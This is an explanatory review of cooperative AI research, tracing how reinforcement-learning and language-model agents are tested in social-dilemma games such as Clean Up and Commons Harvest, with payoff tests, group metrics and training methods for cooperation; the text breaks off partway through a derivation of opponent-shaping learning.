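# Testing cooperation between AI agents: from reinforcement-learning games to language models

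## Why cooperation was studied in games with learning agents

Cooperative AI is the part of artificial intelligence research that looks for ways people and machines can improve their joint welfare. In much of its experimental work, researchers put several agents, which are programs that take in a situation and choose actions, into a small simulated world that resembles an early video game. They set the rules so that what benefits an individual agent harms the group if every agent does it, and they record how the agents behave. Until about 2023, the agents were mostly reinforcement learners, which start with no knowledge and improve by trial and error. Since then, researchers have increasingly used language models, the systems behind chatbots, as the agents, and it is an open question how much of the earlier work applies to them.

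### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning an agent goes round a loop. It receives an observation (the part of the map near it, for instance), takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a number. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training changes the policy so that the expected total of rewards goes up. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, give the usual form of that total:

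r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After every step, it moves that estimate slightly towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new situation s′. The agent learns without examples of good actions. It acts at random at first, then more often takes the actions that led to reward.

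In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues applied this method to a two-player game called Gathering, using a neural network to produce the estimates. The agents move around a grid collecting apples worth one point each. An agent sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and it has eight actions: step in any of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam. With γ at 0.99, an apple collected 100 time steps from now is worth a little over a third as much as one collected now.

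A second player makes the learning problem much harder. Q-learning is proven to find the best policy for a single learner in a finite world, under certain conditions on its step sizes, but the proof assumes that the world's rules don't change. When two agents learn side by side, each agent's behaviour is part of the other's environment, so that environment keeps changing as they learn. This is called non-stationarity. For example, a safe route to the apples stops being safe once the other agent has learned to use its beam. The number of joint moves also grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two agents with eight actions each have 64 joint moves per step, and seven have more than two million.

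In the 2017 experiments, each agent treated the other as part of its environment, so that environment changed as the other agent learned. The experimenters considered this realistic because people also adapt to one another. But Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* that a policy that works with one fixed set of partners may be useless when the partners change.

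### Social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. The textbook case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the version Leibo and Zambaldi's team printed, the payoffs are as follows, with player A's first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
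|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore earns more by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So two players who each reason correctly earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had cooperated.

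The four payoffs have standard names: R, the reward for mutual cooperation (3 here); P, the punishment for mutual defection (1); T, the temptation to defect on a cooperator (4); and S, the sucker's payoff (0). A two-player game of this kind is a social dilemma when R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and when players have at least one of two motives to defect, greed or fear. Greed is present when T > R, because exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating too. Fear is present when P > S, because defecting protects a player from being the only cooperator. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, which makes it a hard case for cooperation.

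In larger groups, the problem takes two forms that recur in this research. One is a public good, which takes money or effort to provide and benefits everyone, whether or not they helped. Suppose five players hold one coin each, and a common pot doubles every coin put into it and splits the total equally among all five. If everyone contributes, everyone ends with two coins. A player who keeps the coin while the other four contribute ends with 2.6. Taking the benefit without contributing is called free-riding. It is always the better choice for the individual here, because each contributor gets back only 0.4 of a coin for every coin put in. But if all five free-ride, each is left with the one coin they started with. In the game Clean Up, the public good is a clean river. Apples grow only while the river is clean enough, and an agent can't pick apples while it is cleaning.

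A common-pool resource is a shared stock that anyone can draw on and that collapses if too much is taken. In the game Commons Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, and a patch that the agents have stripped bare stays bare. The group fails when its members take too many apples, whereas in Clean Up it fails when they clean too little. A lone cooperator may also achieve less in Commons Harvest, because the next agent may take the apple it left on the tree. In Clean Up, a single agent that cleans the river produces apples, even if others eat them.

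Both games are sequential social dilemmas, in which cooperating is a course of behaviour over many steps and not a single choice.

### What the 2020 agenda asked for

Games for studying cooperation existed by 2020, but they were a side interest in a field whose famous results came from chess, Go, poker and StarCraft. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argued that the field should pay more attention to cooperation. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is nothing to cooperate about. Such games are also unusual. Of the 144 distinct games in which two players have two choices each and rank the outcomes, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Researchers had favoured games of pure conflict partly because computers can find their solutions efficiently, and those solutions guarantee a player a minimum result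 whatever the opponent does. To measure this bias, Dafoe and colleagues sorted multi-agent papers by keyword, which they call a rough proxy, and counted citations. Work on conflict received around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations made by papers in machine learning and reinforcement learning, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent papers.

The agenda named four capabilities that cooperation draws on: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions such as norms or laws. The prisoner's dilemma shows why understanding and communication are not enough. Both players already know all the payoffs, so more information or talk doesn't change the outcome. A commitment does change it, because if A can bind itself to cooperate exactly when B does, B's best reply is to cooperate. Repetition can also encourage cooperation,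 since a player who expects to meet the same partner again can answer defection with defection and cooperation with cooperation, a strategy known as tit-for-tat.

To develop such capabilities in machines, Dafoe and colleagues wanted training environments in which they are "crucial to success, non-trivial, learnable, and measurable". Meeting all four requirements is hard. Go doesn't meet the first, because it involves no cooperation. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma is trivial, because cooperating only means choosing one of two options. The capabilities must be learnable because agents trained by trial and error can't improve unless some of their attempts earn a reward. A simulated world with a river to clean comes much closer to meeting all four requirements. Dafoe and colleagues also raised the possibility of environments that test for a disposition to coerce, because an agent that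 can read a partner's intentions can use that skill to make threats as well as agreements.

Seven of the eight authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and two of them, Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel, had co-written the 2017 paper on Gathering. They acknowledge that they are especially impressed by deep learning and reinforcement learning, and that builders of social platforms would see the problem differently. Their argument for simulated environments rests largely on the needs of reinforcement learning, which cannot work without an environment that provides rewards. This is a good reason for reinforcement learning researchers to build such environments, but a weaker reason to expect the results to hold for other kinds of agents.

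### What trained agents offered an experimenter

Gathering shows why researchers found these games attractive. An agent hit twice by the beam leaves the game for a set number of steps. The hit itself earns nothing, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself, and the experimenters could use the number of shots as a measure of aggression. They could also vary how fast apples grow back and how long a tagged agent stays out. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often in worlds with scarce apples or long absences, and less in worlds with plentiful apples or short absences. It would be very difficult to run a comparable experiment on people, with full control over the scarcity of a resource and a record of every hostile act.

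Repeating a simulated experiment also takes little labour, though it may take a lot of computation. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) trained each type of agent three separate times in each of their worlds, for a billion steps per agent. Because the agents began with no knowledge, any cooperation or conflict had to come from the learning rule and the world. Researchers could therefore study what social effects a given learning rule produces, which was the question Leibo and Zambaldi's team had set out to answer.

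Agapiou and colleagues were unhappy that one group of researchers builds AI capabilities while another studies the social consequences afterwards. They proposed that simulated societies of learning agents, somewhat like the agent-based models that economists use, might let the builders see some of those consequences early. This assumes that groups of simple trained agents go wrong in the same ways that deployed systems will. The agents in Gathering used networks with two hidden layers of 32 units each, so their failures probably don't cover everything that can go wrong between more capable systems.

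Language models were hardly an alternative at the time. The 2020 agenda mentions GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, as the state of the art in generating text and in connection with writing assistants, but never as a player in a game. The work it cites on Diplomacy, a board game famous for its negotiations, uses the version in which players cannot talk. The first Melting Pot suite left out communication and language, though Leibo and colleagues saw no reason others could not add them later.

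### How a language-model agent differs

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A language-model agent is a program in which such a model reads a description of the situation and chooses an action. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, write the agent's policy as π = LLM(f(o)). Here o is the observation, LLM is the large language model, and f is the scaffold, the code around the model that supplies its prompts, memory and tools. In the contest they describe, entrants submitted only scaffolds, so that nobody could win by paying for a stronger model.

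*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example from extended versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest. At every step the model receives a fixed explanation of the rules, followed by a message showing the 11 × 11 squares around the agent, the available actions and their immediate effects, a record of what the agent has found out so far, and its own notes. The model replies with one action and at most one change to the notes. If the reply is malformed, the agent stands still for that step. After each trial the model condenses its notes into a short list of lessons and plans, and the game starts again on the same map.

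An agent in the original Melting Pot receives no rules and has to discover them by exploring. The language model, by contrast, reads most of the rules before its first move, although Guo and colleagues deliberately hide some, such as which pair of tools removes which kind of dirt. It also starts with what it learned from its training text, which includes a good deal about shared pastures and prisoner's dilemmas. Its network stays fixed, so it adapts only through changes in the text it is given. An episode lasts five trials of at most 400 steps, so the agent has at most 2,000 steps to adapt, compared with a billion for the agents of *Melting Pot 2.0*.

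Reward changes a reinforcement learner's policy, whereas the agents in *OpenSocialJax* receive their score as a line in the prompt. The score's effect depends on how the model interprets it. The Gathering result, that scarcity leads to aggression, describes how agents with a particular learning rule behave in a particular environment. Without that learning rule, the result may still hold for other reasons, or it may not, so the experiment has to be run again.

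Some studies mix the two approaches. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes small language models trained directly on Clean Up and Commons Harvest, so their training again involves a learning rule. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), the language model writes a policy for the game instead of picking each move.

### From the first grid games to language models

- **2017:** Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues publish Gathering and a hunting game, Wolfpack, and describe both as sequential social dilemmas.
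- **2020:** Dafoe and colleagues set out the agenda for cooperative AI, in time for a December workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.
- **2021:** DeepMind researchers release Melting Pot, which tests trained agents in the company of partners they have not met, in more than 80 scenarios.
- **2022:** Version 2.0 enlarges the suite to over 50 worlds and over 250 scenarios.
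- **2023:** A public contest invites outside teams to enter agents in Melting Pot.
- **2024:** The Concordia contest at NeurIPS carries the same kind of test over to language-model agents, in situations described in words. Smith and colleagues report the results the following year.
- **2026:** Language models play the old grid games. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* appears in March, *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* in August, and in October Guo and colleagues publish their comparison of eight current models. Leibo, first author of the 2017 paper, is among their co-authors.

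## Building a dilemma and checking that it is one

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player chooses between two options in a payoff table. In a simulated world, an agent instead steps, turns, picks things up and fires a beam, so the designer has to write rules that make some patterns of these actions cooperation and others defection.

The most literal way to build a dilemma into a game world is to program the payoff table into it. Melting Pot has a family of games whose names end in "in the Matrix", where players walk around collecting coloured tokens. In *Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix*, green tokens stand for cooperating and red ones for defecting. When one player hits another with its beam, the program rewards both according to the tokens they hold. Suppose the player who fires has three green tokens and one red, and its target has one of each. The first player's strategy is then three-quarters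 cooperation and the second's is half. With the payoffs used earlier (3, 0, 4 and 1), the first receives 1.75 and the second 2.75. The player who receives less then leaves the game for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps, as Leibo and colleagues explain in the Melting Pot paper. The table doesn't include that penalty, so a cooperator who meets a defector loses more than the table shows.

Clean Up and Commons Harvest have rules for dirt, apples and movement, but no payoff table. The payoffs depend on what the players do, so researchers have to measure them to find out whether such a game is a social dilemma.

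### The rules of Clean Up and Commons Harvest

The two games share most of their mechanics. In Melting Pot, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and every player takes one action per step. The moves are much the same as in Gathering, and an apple is again worth one point. A player sees an area of 11 × 11 squares, with nine rows ahead, one behind, and five columns to either side.

Clean Up has seven players, an orchard and a river. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate. The dirtier the river, the more slowly apples grow, and above a certain level of pollution they stop growing. Players can clean the river only a short distance in front of them, so they have to leave the orchard to do it. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used a five-player version that starts with pollution just past the level at which apples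 stop growing, so nobody can earn anything until someone cleans.

Suppose a player stands in the orchard with an apple two squares ahead and the river out of view. It can earn a point by taking two steps forward. If it goes to clean the river instead, it earns nothing for the walk or the cleaning. Its work lets new apples grow in the orchard, where the other players may reach them first.

The open version of Commons Harvest has sixteen players and no river. The chance that a picked apple grows back depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. The waiting times below are calculated from those chances, assuming the number of nearby apples stays the same.

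| Apples remaining nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 0.025 | 40 steps |
| Two | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| One | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| None | 0 | Never |

A player alone on the map has no reason to take the last apple in a patch until the episode is nearly over, but a player with fifteen rivals has a reason to take it sooner.

The beam lets players interfere with one another. In Melting Pot's Clean Up, a hit removes a player for 50 steps. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), the game from which Commons Harvest derives removes a player for 25 steps. As in Gathering, a hit earns nothing, and the player who fires loses time aiming. Hughes and colleagues replaced removal with a fine, where the player who fires loses one point and the target loses 50.

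These details matter when comparing results. With one apple nearby, the chance of regrowth was 0.01 per step in the 2017 game, 0.005 in the 2018 version and 0.001 in Melting Pot. A group that keeps its orchard alive in the 2017 game might well lose it in Melting Pot.

### The inequalities

Leibo and colleagues proposed a test for two-player worlds in 2017. The experimenter collects one set of policies that count as cooperating and another that count as defecting, plays them against each other in every combination, and averages the returns. The averages take the place of R, P, T and S in the payoff table. The world is a sequential social dilemma if these averages satisfy the inequalities given earlier from at least some starting states.

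In Gathering, the cooperators were policies trained with plentiful apples and short absences, and the defectors were policies trained with scarce apples and long absences. Most of the resulting dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a single prey and earn more if both are nearby when one catches it. Depending on the settings, Wolfpack also produced games of chicken, where only greed gives a reason to defect, and stag hunts, where only fear does.

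A full table becomes unwieldy in larger groups, since five players with two choices each have 32 possible combinations. Hughes and colleagues therefore considered only how many players cooperate. Let C(l) be the average return of a cooperator when l of the other players cooperate, and D(l) the average return of a defector in the same company. A world with N players is a sequential social dilemma if:

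- each player earns more when all cooperate than when all defect: C(N − 1) > D(0);
- a cooperator earns more when all the others cooperate than when none do: C(N − 1) > C(0);
- there is fear, greed or both. Fear means that D(l) > C(l) when few others cooperate, and greed means that D(l) > C(l) when many do.

(Hughes and colleagues write R_c and R_d, and sometimes count the player itself among the cooperators and sometimes not. Counting only the others avoids the confusion.)

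The two-player test also required that 2R > T + S, which rules out games where players do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating. The version for larger groups has no equivalent condition, so a world can pass even if the group earns most when some members defect. This could easily happen in Clean Up if "cooperating" meant cleaning all the time, because somebody has to pick apples for the group to earn anything.

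Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma intertemporal if defecting is always the best policy over a short enough period. Both games qualify, since eating an apple brings an immediate reward and the damage to the group comes later.

### A worked example and its diagram

In an invented example with five players, each player who cleans gives everyone 2 points, including itself, and loses 5. If l others clean, a cleaner gets 2(l + 1) − 5 = 2l − 3, and a player who doesn't clean gets 2l.

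| Others cleaning (l) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner, C(l) | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Non-cleaner, D(l) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The game meets every condition for a social dilemma. Each player earns 5 if all five clean and 0 if none do, so the group is better off cooperating. A player who cleans alone gets −3, which is worse than the 5 it would get if everyone cleaned. Fear gives players a reason to defect, because when nobody else cleans, a player gets −3 by cleaning and 0 by staying away. Greed gives them another, because when the other four clean, a player gets 5 by cleaning and 8 by staying away.

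This game is a dilemma only when the deduction for cleaning is between 2 points, the cleaner's own benefit, and 10, the benefit to the whole group. If the deduction were 1 point, a cleaner would always earn more than a non-cleaner, and there would be no reason to defect. If it were 12, five cleaners would end up with −2 each and would do better not to clean.

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots the curves C(l) and D(l) against the number of other cooperators. Where the defectors' curve is higher, it shows fear on the left of the diagram and greed on the right. In the invented game, the curves are parallel lines, with the defectors' line 3 points higher. A player gains by defecting whatever the others do, so the only stable outcome is that nobody cleans.

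When the curves cross, some cooperation can be stable. In a stag hunt, the cooperators' curve is higher on the right, where many others cooperate, so no one gains by defecting when everyone cooperates. In chicken, it is higher on the left, where few others cooperate, and the stable outcome is a mixture of cooperators and defectors.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, drew such diagrams for nine worlds, most of them adapted from Melting Pot. They used agents trained on the whole group's reward as cooperators and agents trained on their own reward as defectors. In the open version of Commons Harvest, the researchers found fear: a single defector severely reduced the others' returns, usually by taking the last apple in a patch. But an agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated. The game therefore looks more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. This is surprising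 because, in the standard economic account of a shared resource, each user gains by taking more, whatever the others do. The defectors here probably do worse because they strip patches that would have kept feeding them too.

The diagram for Clean Up showed greed. In this version, no apples grew until at least three agents were cleaning, so a lone cleaner produced nothing for itself or anyone else.

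### Measuring the group

Passing the test shows that players have a reason to defect. Perolat and colleagues defined four measures of how a group of agents actually fares. In the formulas, N is the number of players, T is the number of steps in an episode, and Rᵢ is the total reward of player i.

Efficiency is the total reward of all players divided by T. It is high when the group collects many apples, even if one player collects most of them.

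Equality captures how evenly the rewards fall. It is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality:

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

The numerator adds up the differences between every pair of players, counting each pair twice. In the invented game, four cleaners and one free-rider earn 3, 3, 3, 3 and 8. The differences add up to 40 and the denominator is 2 × 5 × 20 = 200, so E is 1 − 40/200 = 0.8. E is 1 when all rewards are equal and 0.2 when one of the five players takes everything. Negative returns distort this scale. One cleaner and four free-riders earn −3, 2, 2, 2 and 2, which also gives 0.2, even though four of the five did equally well. The Melting Pot paper avoids the problem by treating negative returns as zero.

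Sustainability is the average time at which players receive their rewards. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a steady harvest gives a value of around 500. If the players strip the orchard within the first 100 steps, the value can't exceed 100.

Peace is the average number of players not serving a time-out. With twelve players and no hits, it is 12, and each 25-step time-out in a 1,000-step episode lowers it by 0.025.

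The measures don't always rise and fall together. At one stage of the 2017 experiments, efficiency and sustainability rose while peace fell, because players who had been shot out of the game couldn't pick apples. The harvest alone would not have revealed the fighting. The four measures also don't show who did the work in a public-goods game, so Hughes and colleagues counted the squares of waste that players removed in Clean Up.

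### Who counts as a cooperator

Before checking any of the test's inequalities, the designer has to choose how to sort policies into cooperating and defecting ones. Leibo and colleagues acknowledged this in 2017 and, because cooperation in a game like Gathering is a matter of degree, suggested setting two thresholds on a measure such as how often an agent fires. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperating, those above the upper one as defecting, and those in between as neither.

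Hughes and colleagues created the two types by changing the game. In Harvest they prevented some agents from picking apples where few were left. In Clean Up they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small reward for the group's success. They say the resulting diagrams "prove" that the games are social dilemmas. That is true for the policies they compared, but an unrestricted agent might find a third policy that earns more reward than either.

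The same world can also yield different diagrams. Perolat and colleagues split players into two groups in four different ways: by whether they could fire, by speed, by how much weight they gave to future rewards, and by the size of their neural networks. Even when players were split by whether they could fire, the diagram changed during training. After 500 episodes, each additional player who stopped firing lowered everyone else's returns, so firing arguably helped the group. After 3,000 episodes, players who fired earned more than those who didn't, whatever the mix, but the group did best when seven players didn't fire. This looks like a dilemma in which firing is defection.

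### Mistaking incompetence for defection

An environment can pose a dilemma and still be a poor test of cooperation because it is too hard to learn. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that even agents that learn successfully may not cooperate, because they may be unable to make credible commitments or may disagree about what is fair. A group may therefore score low because its agents never learned to play, or because capable agents are stuck in a bad outcome.

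Melting Pot's *Collaborative Cooking* is a clear case of agents failing to learn a game rather than acting selfishly. Players prepare dishes together and have little reason to work against one another, yet none of the agents that Leibo and colleagues trained scored above random play, even with their training partners. *Clean Up* is more ambiguous. Only agents trained on the group's reward did significantly better than random. The selfish agents may have been free-riding, or they may never have discovered that cleaning leads to apples.

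One way to separate the two explanations is to remove the conflict of interest and see how much difficulty remains. In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues varied how much an agent's training reward depended on what the others earned. In Clean Up, agents trained only on their own reward scored 0. When a point earned by another player counted half as much as one's own, the average score was 1,780. When it counted equally, the score fell to 970. Fully shared reward leaves no selfish reason to avoid cleaning, so that drop must come from the difficulty of learning, probably because an agent can't easily tell which of its actions helped to earn a reward that everyone receives.

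Another check is to let an agent play alone. Perolat and colleagues found that a single agent learned to harvest sustainably, which suggests that the presence of other players contributed to the groups' failure. The control isn't perfect, because the lone agent had a smaller map.

An agent can also appear cooperative because it lacks the skill to act aggressively. In Gathering, the hard skill to learn is aiming at a moving rival, and agents with larger networks fired more, so a peaceful agent may simply have poor aim. In Wolfpack, the hard skill is hunting together, and larger networks made agents more cooperative.

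Language models reduce some of these difficulties. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) try to show formally that their text game is a sequential social dilemma too. Each agent states how much it will take from a shared stock, and what remains is multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to a maximum. An agent cooperates by naming a smaller number, so it doesn't need to walk or aim, but it still has to judge how much is safe to take. Guo and colleagues also apply the inequalities to language-model agents in *OpenSocialJax*, but some of the cleaning rules are hidden, so the river may again be dirty only because no agent knows how to clean it.

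## Training agents to cooperate

The first agents trained in these games received rewards only for the apples they collected themselves. In results published in 2017, they often came into conflict and showed very little restraint. From late 2017, other teams tried to train agents to cooperate. Most changed the reward that agents learn from, and one changed the learning rule.

### Self-interest in Gathering

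In Gathering, agents were more aggressive when apples were scarce, and this difference appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Leibo and colleagues found that when further training changed how often agents fired, it almost always made them fire more.

They also varied the agents while keeping the rules the same. Agents with a higher discount factor, which gives later rewards more weight, were more aggressive. Firing benefits an agent only afterwards, when it can pick apples without a rival, so an agent that heavily discounts the future has less reason to learn it. But when apples in Gathering grew back faster than a single agent could collect them, even patient agents stayed peaceful. In the theory of repeated games, by contrast, patience helps cooperation, because a patient player has more to lose from later retaliation.

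Agents also fired less when they had a larger memory buffer, the store of recent experience they learn from. Leibo and colleagues think this is because extra practice improves dodging more than aiming. It is hard to say what this result implies for agents that don't learn this way.

### Collapse and recovery in Harvest

Perolat and colleagues trained twelve agents in Harvest, the forerunner of Commons Harvest, and the group went through three phases. In the first, about 900 episodes long, the agents began by moving at random and picking any apples they came across. Apples stayed plentiful, and the group's harvest was already close to its peak for the whole run. The agents found no use for the beam and fired it less and less.

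Then the agents became good at picking apples. They headed for the densest patches and harvested as fast as they could. At the worst point, they stripped the map about halfway through each episode and collected less than half as many apples as at the start of training. The harvest fell because the agents had become more skilled; their goals had not changed, since each had learned from its own reward all along.

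The harvest began to recover around episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above its original level. The agents had learned to remove one another rather than to hold back, first when apples were very scarce and later when there were more. Each hit left fewer agents harvesting for a while, which gave the apples time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues ran the experiment without the beam, the agents often used up the apples before the end of the episode, and sustainability finished considerably lower.

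In another version, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably there. It earned more than the other eleven, which generally exhausted the rest of the map. Perolat and colleagues then let every agent fire again and added walls that gave some regions a single entrance. Rewards became more unequal, because the first agent to learn to guard an entrance could keep most of the apples for a long time. Where one region was richer than the others, the rest of the group never caught up.

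This is a reasonable model of one way people protect a shared resource, and Perolat and colleagues point to real fisheries with territories. But it is a poor way to produce cooperation, because it works by excluding members of the group.

### Penalties for unequal rewards

In 2018 Hughes and colleagues tried giving agents a dislike of inequality. They took the idea from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who had used it to explain why people in laboratory games often give up money to make an outcome fairer. Player i's utility is:

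Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the player's own reward, N is the number of players, and the sums run over all the other players. The α term penalizes the player for having less than others, and the β term penalizes the player for having more. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these terms envy and guilt.

In the invented cleaning game from the previous section, guilt has less effect on a player when more of the others free-ride. If the other four players clean, a player gets 5 by cleaning and 8 by staying away. But staying away puts it 5 points ahead of each of the four, so the guilt term deducts 5β, and cleaning becomes the better choice once β is above 0.6. If one of the four stops cleaning, the player gets 3 by cleaning and 6 by staying away, but staying away puts it ahead of only three others, so β has to be above 0.8. If only one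 other player cleans, β has to be above 2.4.

Hughes and colleagues compared running totals of each agent's rewards, with older rewards gradually fading, and let every agent see everyone's total. Rewards in a simulated world arrive at different times, so comparing them step by step would make little sense. An agent receives the penalty at each step for as long as the gap between totals remains.

Guilt worked best in Clean Up and envy in Harvest. In Clean Up, groups of five guilty agents collected far more than ordinary agents, and two of the five did most of the cleaning. Envy did not help, perhaps because punishing a free-rider may push it to try something else but doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, even when all five agents had it, whereas a single envious agent was enough to make the harvest sustainable. It used the beam, which in this version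 fines its target, and had a reason to do so because fining a greedy neighbour narrows the gap between them.

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty in Clean Up, its benefit disappeared. In Harvest, the envy penalty also had to coincide with the overharvesting to help. This suggests that the penalties work partly by lowering an agent's score at once, so that it doesn't have to connect an apple eaten now with a bare orchard hundreds of steps later.

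Both versions assume that agents can see one another's rewards, which competing companies' systems might well keep private. Guilt also works only if most of the group has it, and Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable". Envy works even if only one agent in five has it, but the group lost much of its harvest to fines.

### Reward for influencing others

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a method that does not use other agents' rewards. They rewarded agents for influencing what other agents do. Each agent's reward is αe + βc, where e is the reward from the game, c measures influence, and α and β are weights (unrelated to those in the inequity formula).

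To calculate c, the program estimates how another agent's next move would have changed if the first agent had acted differently. Suppose a neighbour goes left with probability 0.9 when the agent steps left, and with probability 0.1 when it steps right. If the agent takes each step half the time, the neighbour goes left with probability 0.5 on average. The influence of a step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the neighbour's probabilities after that step and its average probabilities. In this example, the influence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the neighbour ignores the agent, the influence is 0. The influence reward is the sum of these values for all the other agents.

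This formula has no term for cooperation, and an agent could presumably influence others by getting in their way. In Clean Up, though, one influence-seeking agent learned to move only when it was going for an apple. Agents at the river could therefore tell from its movements whether apples had appeared in places they couldn't see.

Jaques and colleagues tested three versions. The basic version uses the other agents' networks to calculate the probabilities of their moves. In the second, agents can send one another symbols, and the influence reward trains only the choice of symbol. A listener can ignore the symbols, so they should influence it only if they help it earn more. In the third, each agent learns to predict the others' moves by watching them, so it doesn't need access to their networks or rewards. The table gives the total reward of five agents at the end of training, alongside the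 2018 paper's figures for inequity aversion.

| Training method | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through symbols | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with predicted moves | 392 | 588 |

Every version beat agents trained on their own reward alone, but no single version beat inequity aversion in both games. The version with the fewest assumptions did best in Clean Up and worst of the three in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues also reported results only for the best settings they found in a search, and these differed between games. For example, the basic version worked best with one influence-seeking agent in Clean Up and three in Harvest.

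They also left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, as Hughes and colleagues had done before them. The group's total in these runs was very high because, as in Perolat and colleagues' recovery phase, the orchard is easier to keep alive with one fewer agent harvesting. Dropping the runs was sensible, since they show that a high total can easily come from something other than restraint.

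### Sharing the reward

A more direct remedy is to reward every agent for the group's success. Jaques and colleagues tried this as a comparison, giving each agent its own reward plus η times the sum of everyone else's. An agent is selfish at η = 0, and at η = 1 it values the others' rewards as much as its own. The best value of η was 0.85 in both games, and the group's total reward rose as expected.

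But the rewards were extremely unequal. In all the settings they tried in Clean Up, they found no group that earned more than 20 points in total with every member earning something. Some agents apparently cleaned for the whole episode while others ate. This is hardly a failure by the standard of the training reward, because a point is worth almost as much to an agent when another agent earns it. Whether it is cooperation depends on whether one thinks cooperation should benefit everyone who takes part.

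Fully shared reward also makes learning harder, as the *SocialJax* results for Clean Up showed. An agent that receives points for other agents' work can learn to do nothing. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem, and Hughes and colleagues note that it gets worse in larger groups.

In the *SocialJax* experiments, Guo and colleagues used a method called reward exchange. Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so with n players its training reward is:

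Uᵢ = s rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σⱼ rⱼ

In a two-player game, s = 2/3 makes the partner's point worth half of one's own. Intermediate values give an agent a stake in the group while still tying its reward partly to its own actions. But the designer has to find a suitable value for each game, and every agent has to give up part of its reward.

Hughes and colleagues had a more basic objection to shared reward, which was that rewarding every agent for the group's total gives them all the same interest. They wanted to find out how individuals with their own interests come to cooperate. They also argued that agents trained this way adapt too closely to the partners they train with, a weakness that Melting Pot's tests with unfamiliar partners can expose.

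### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) changed how agents learn without changing their rewards. Their method, LOLA, began a line of work called opponent shaping, in which an agent tries to steer how its partner learns.

Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for agent 1's expected total reward. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁ while treating θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

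V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂

The term Δθ₂ is the step that agent 2 is about to take to improve its own reward, and η is its learning rate. This step depends on θ₁, because what pays for agent 2 depends on how agent 1 behaves. For small steps, the new objective is roughly

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂

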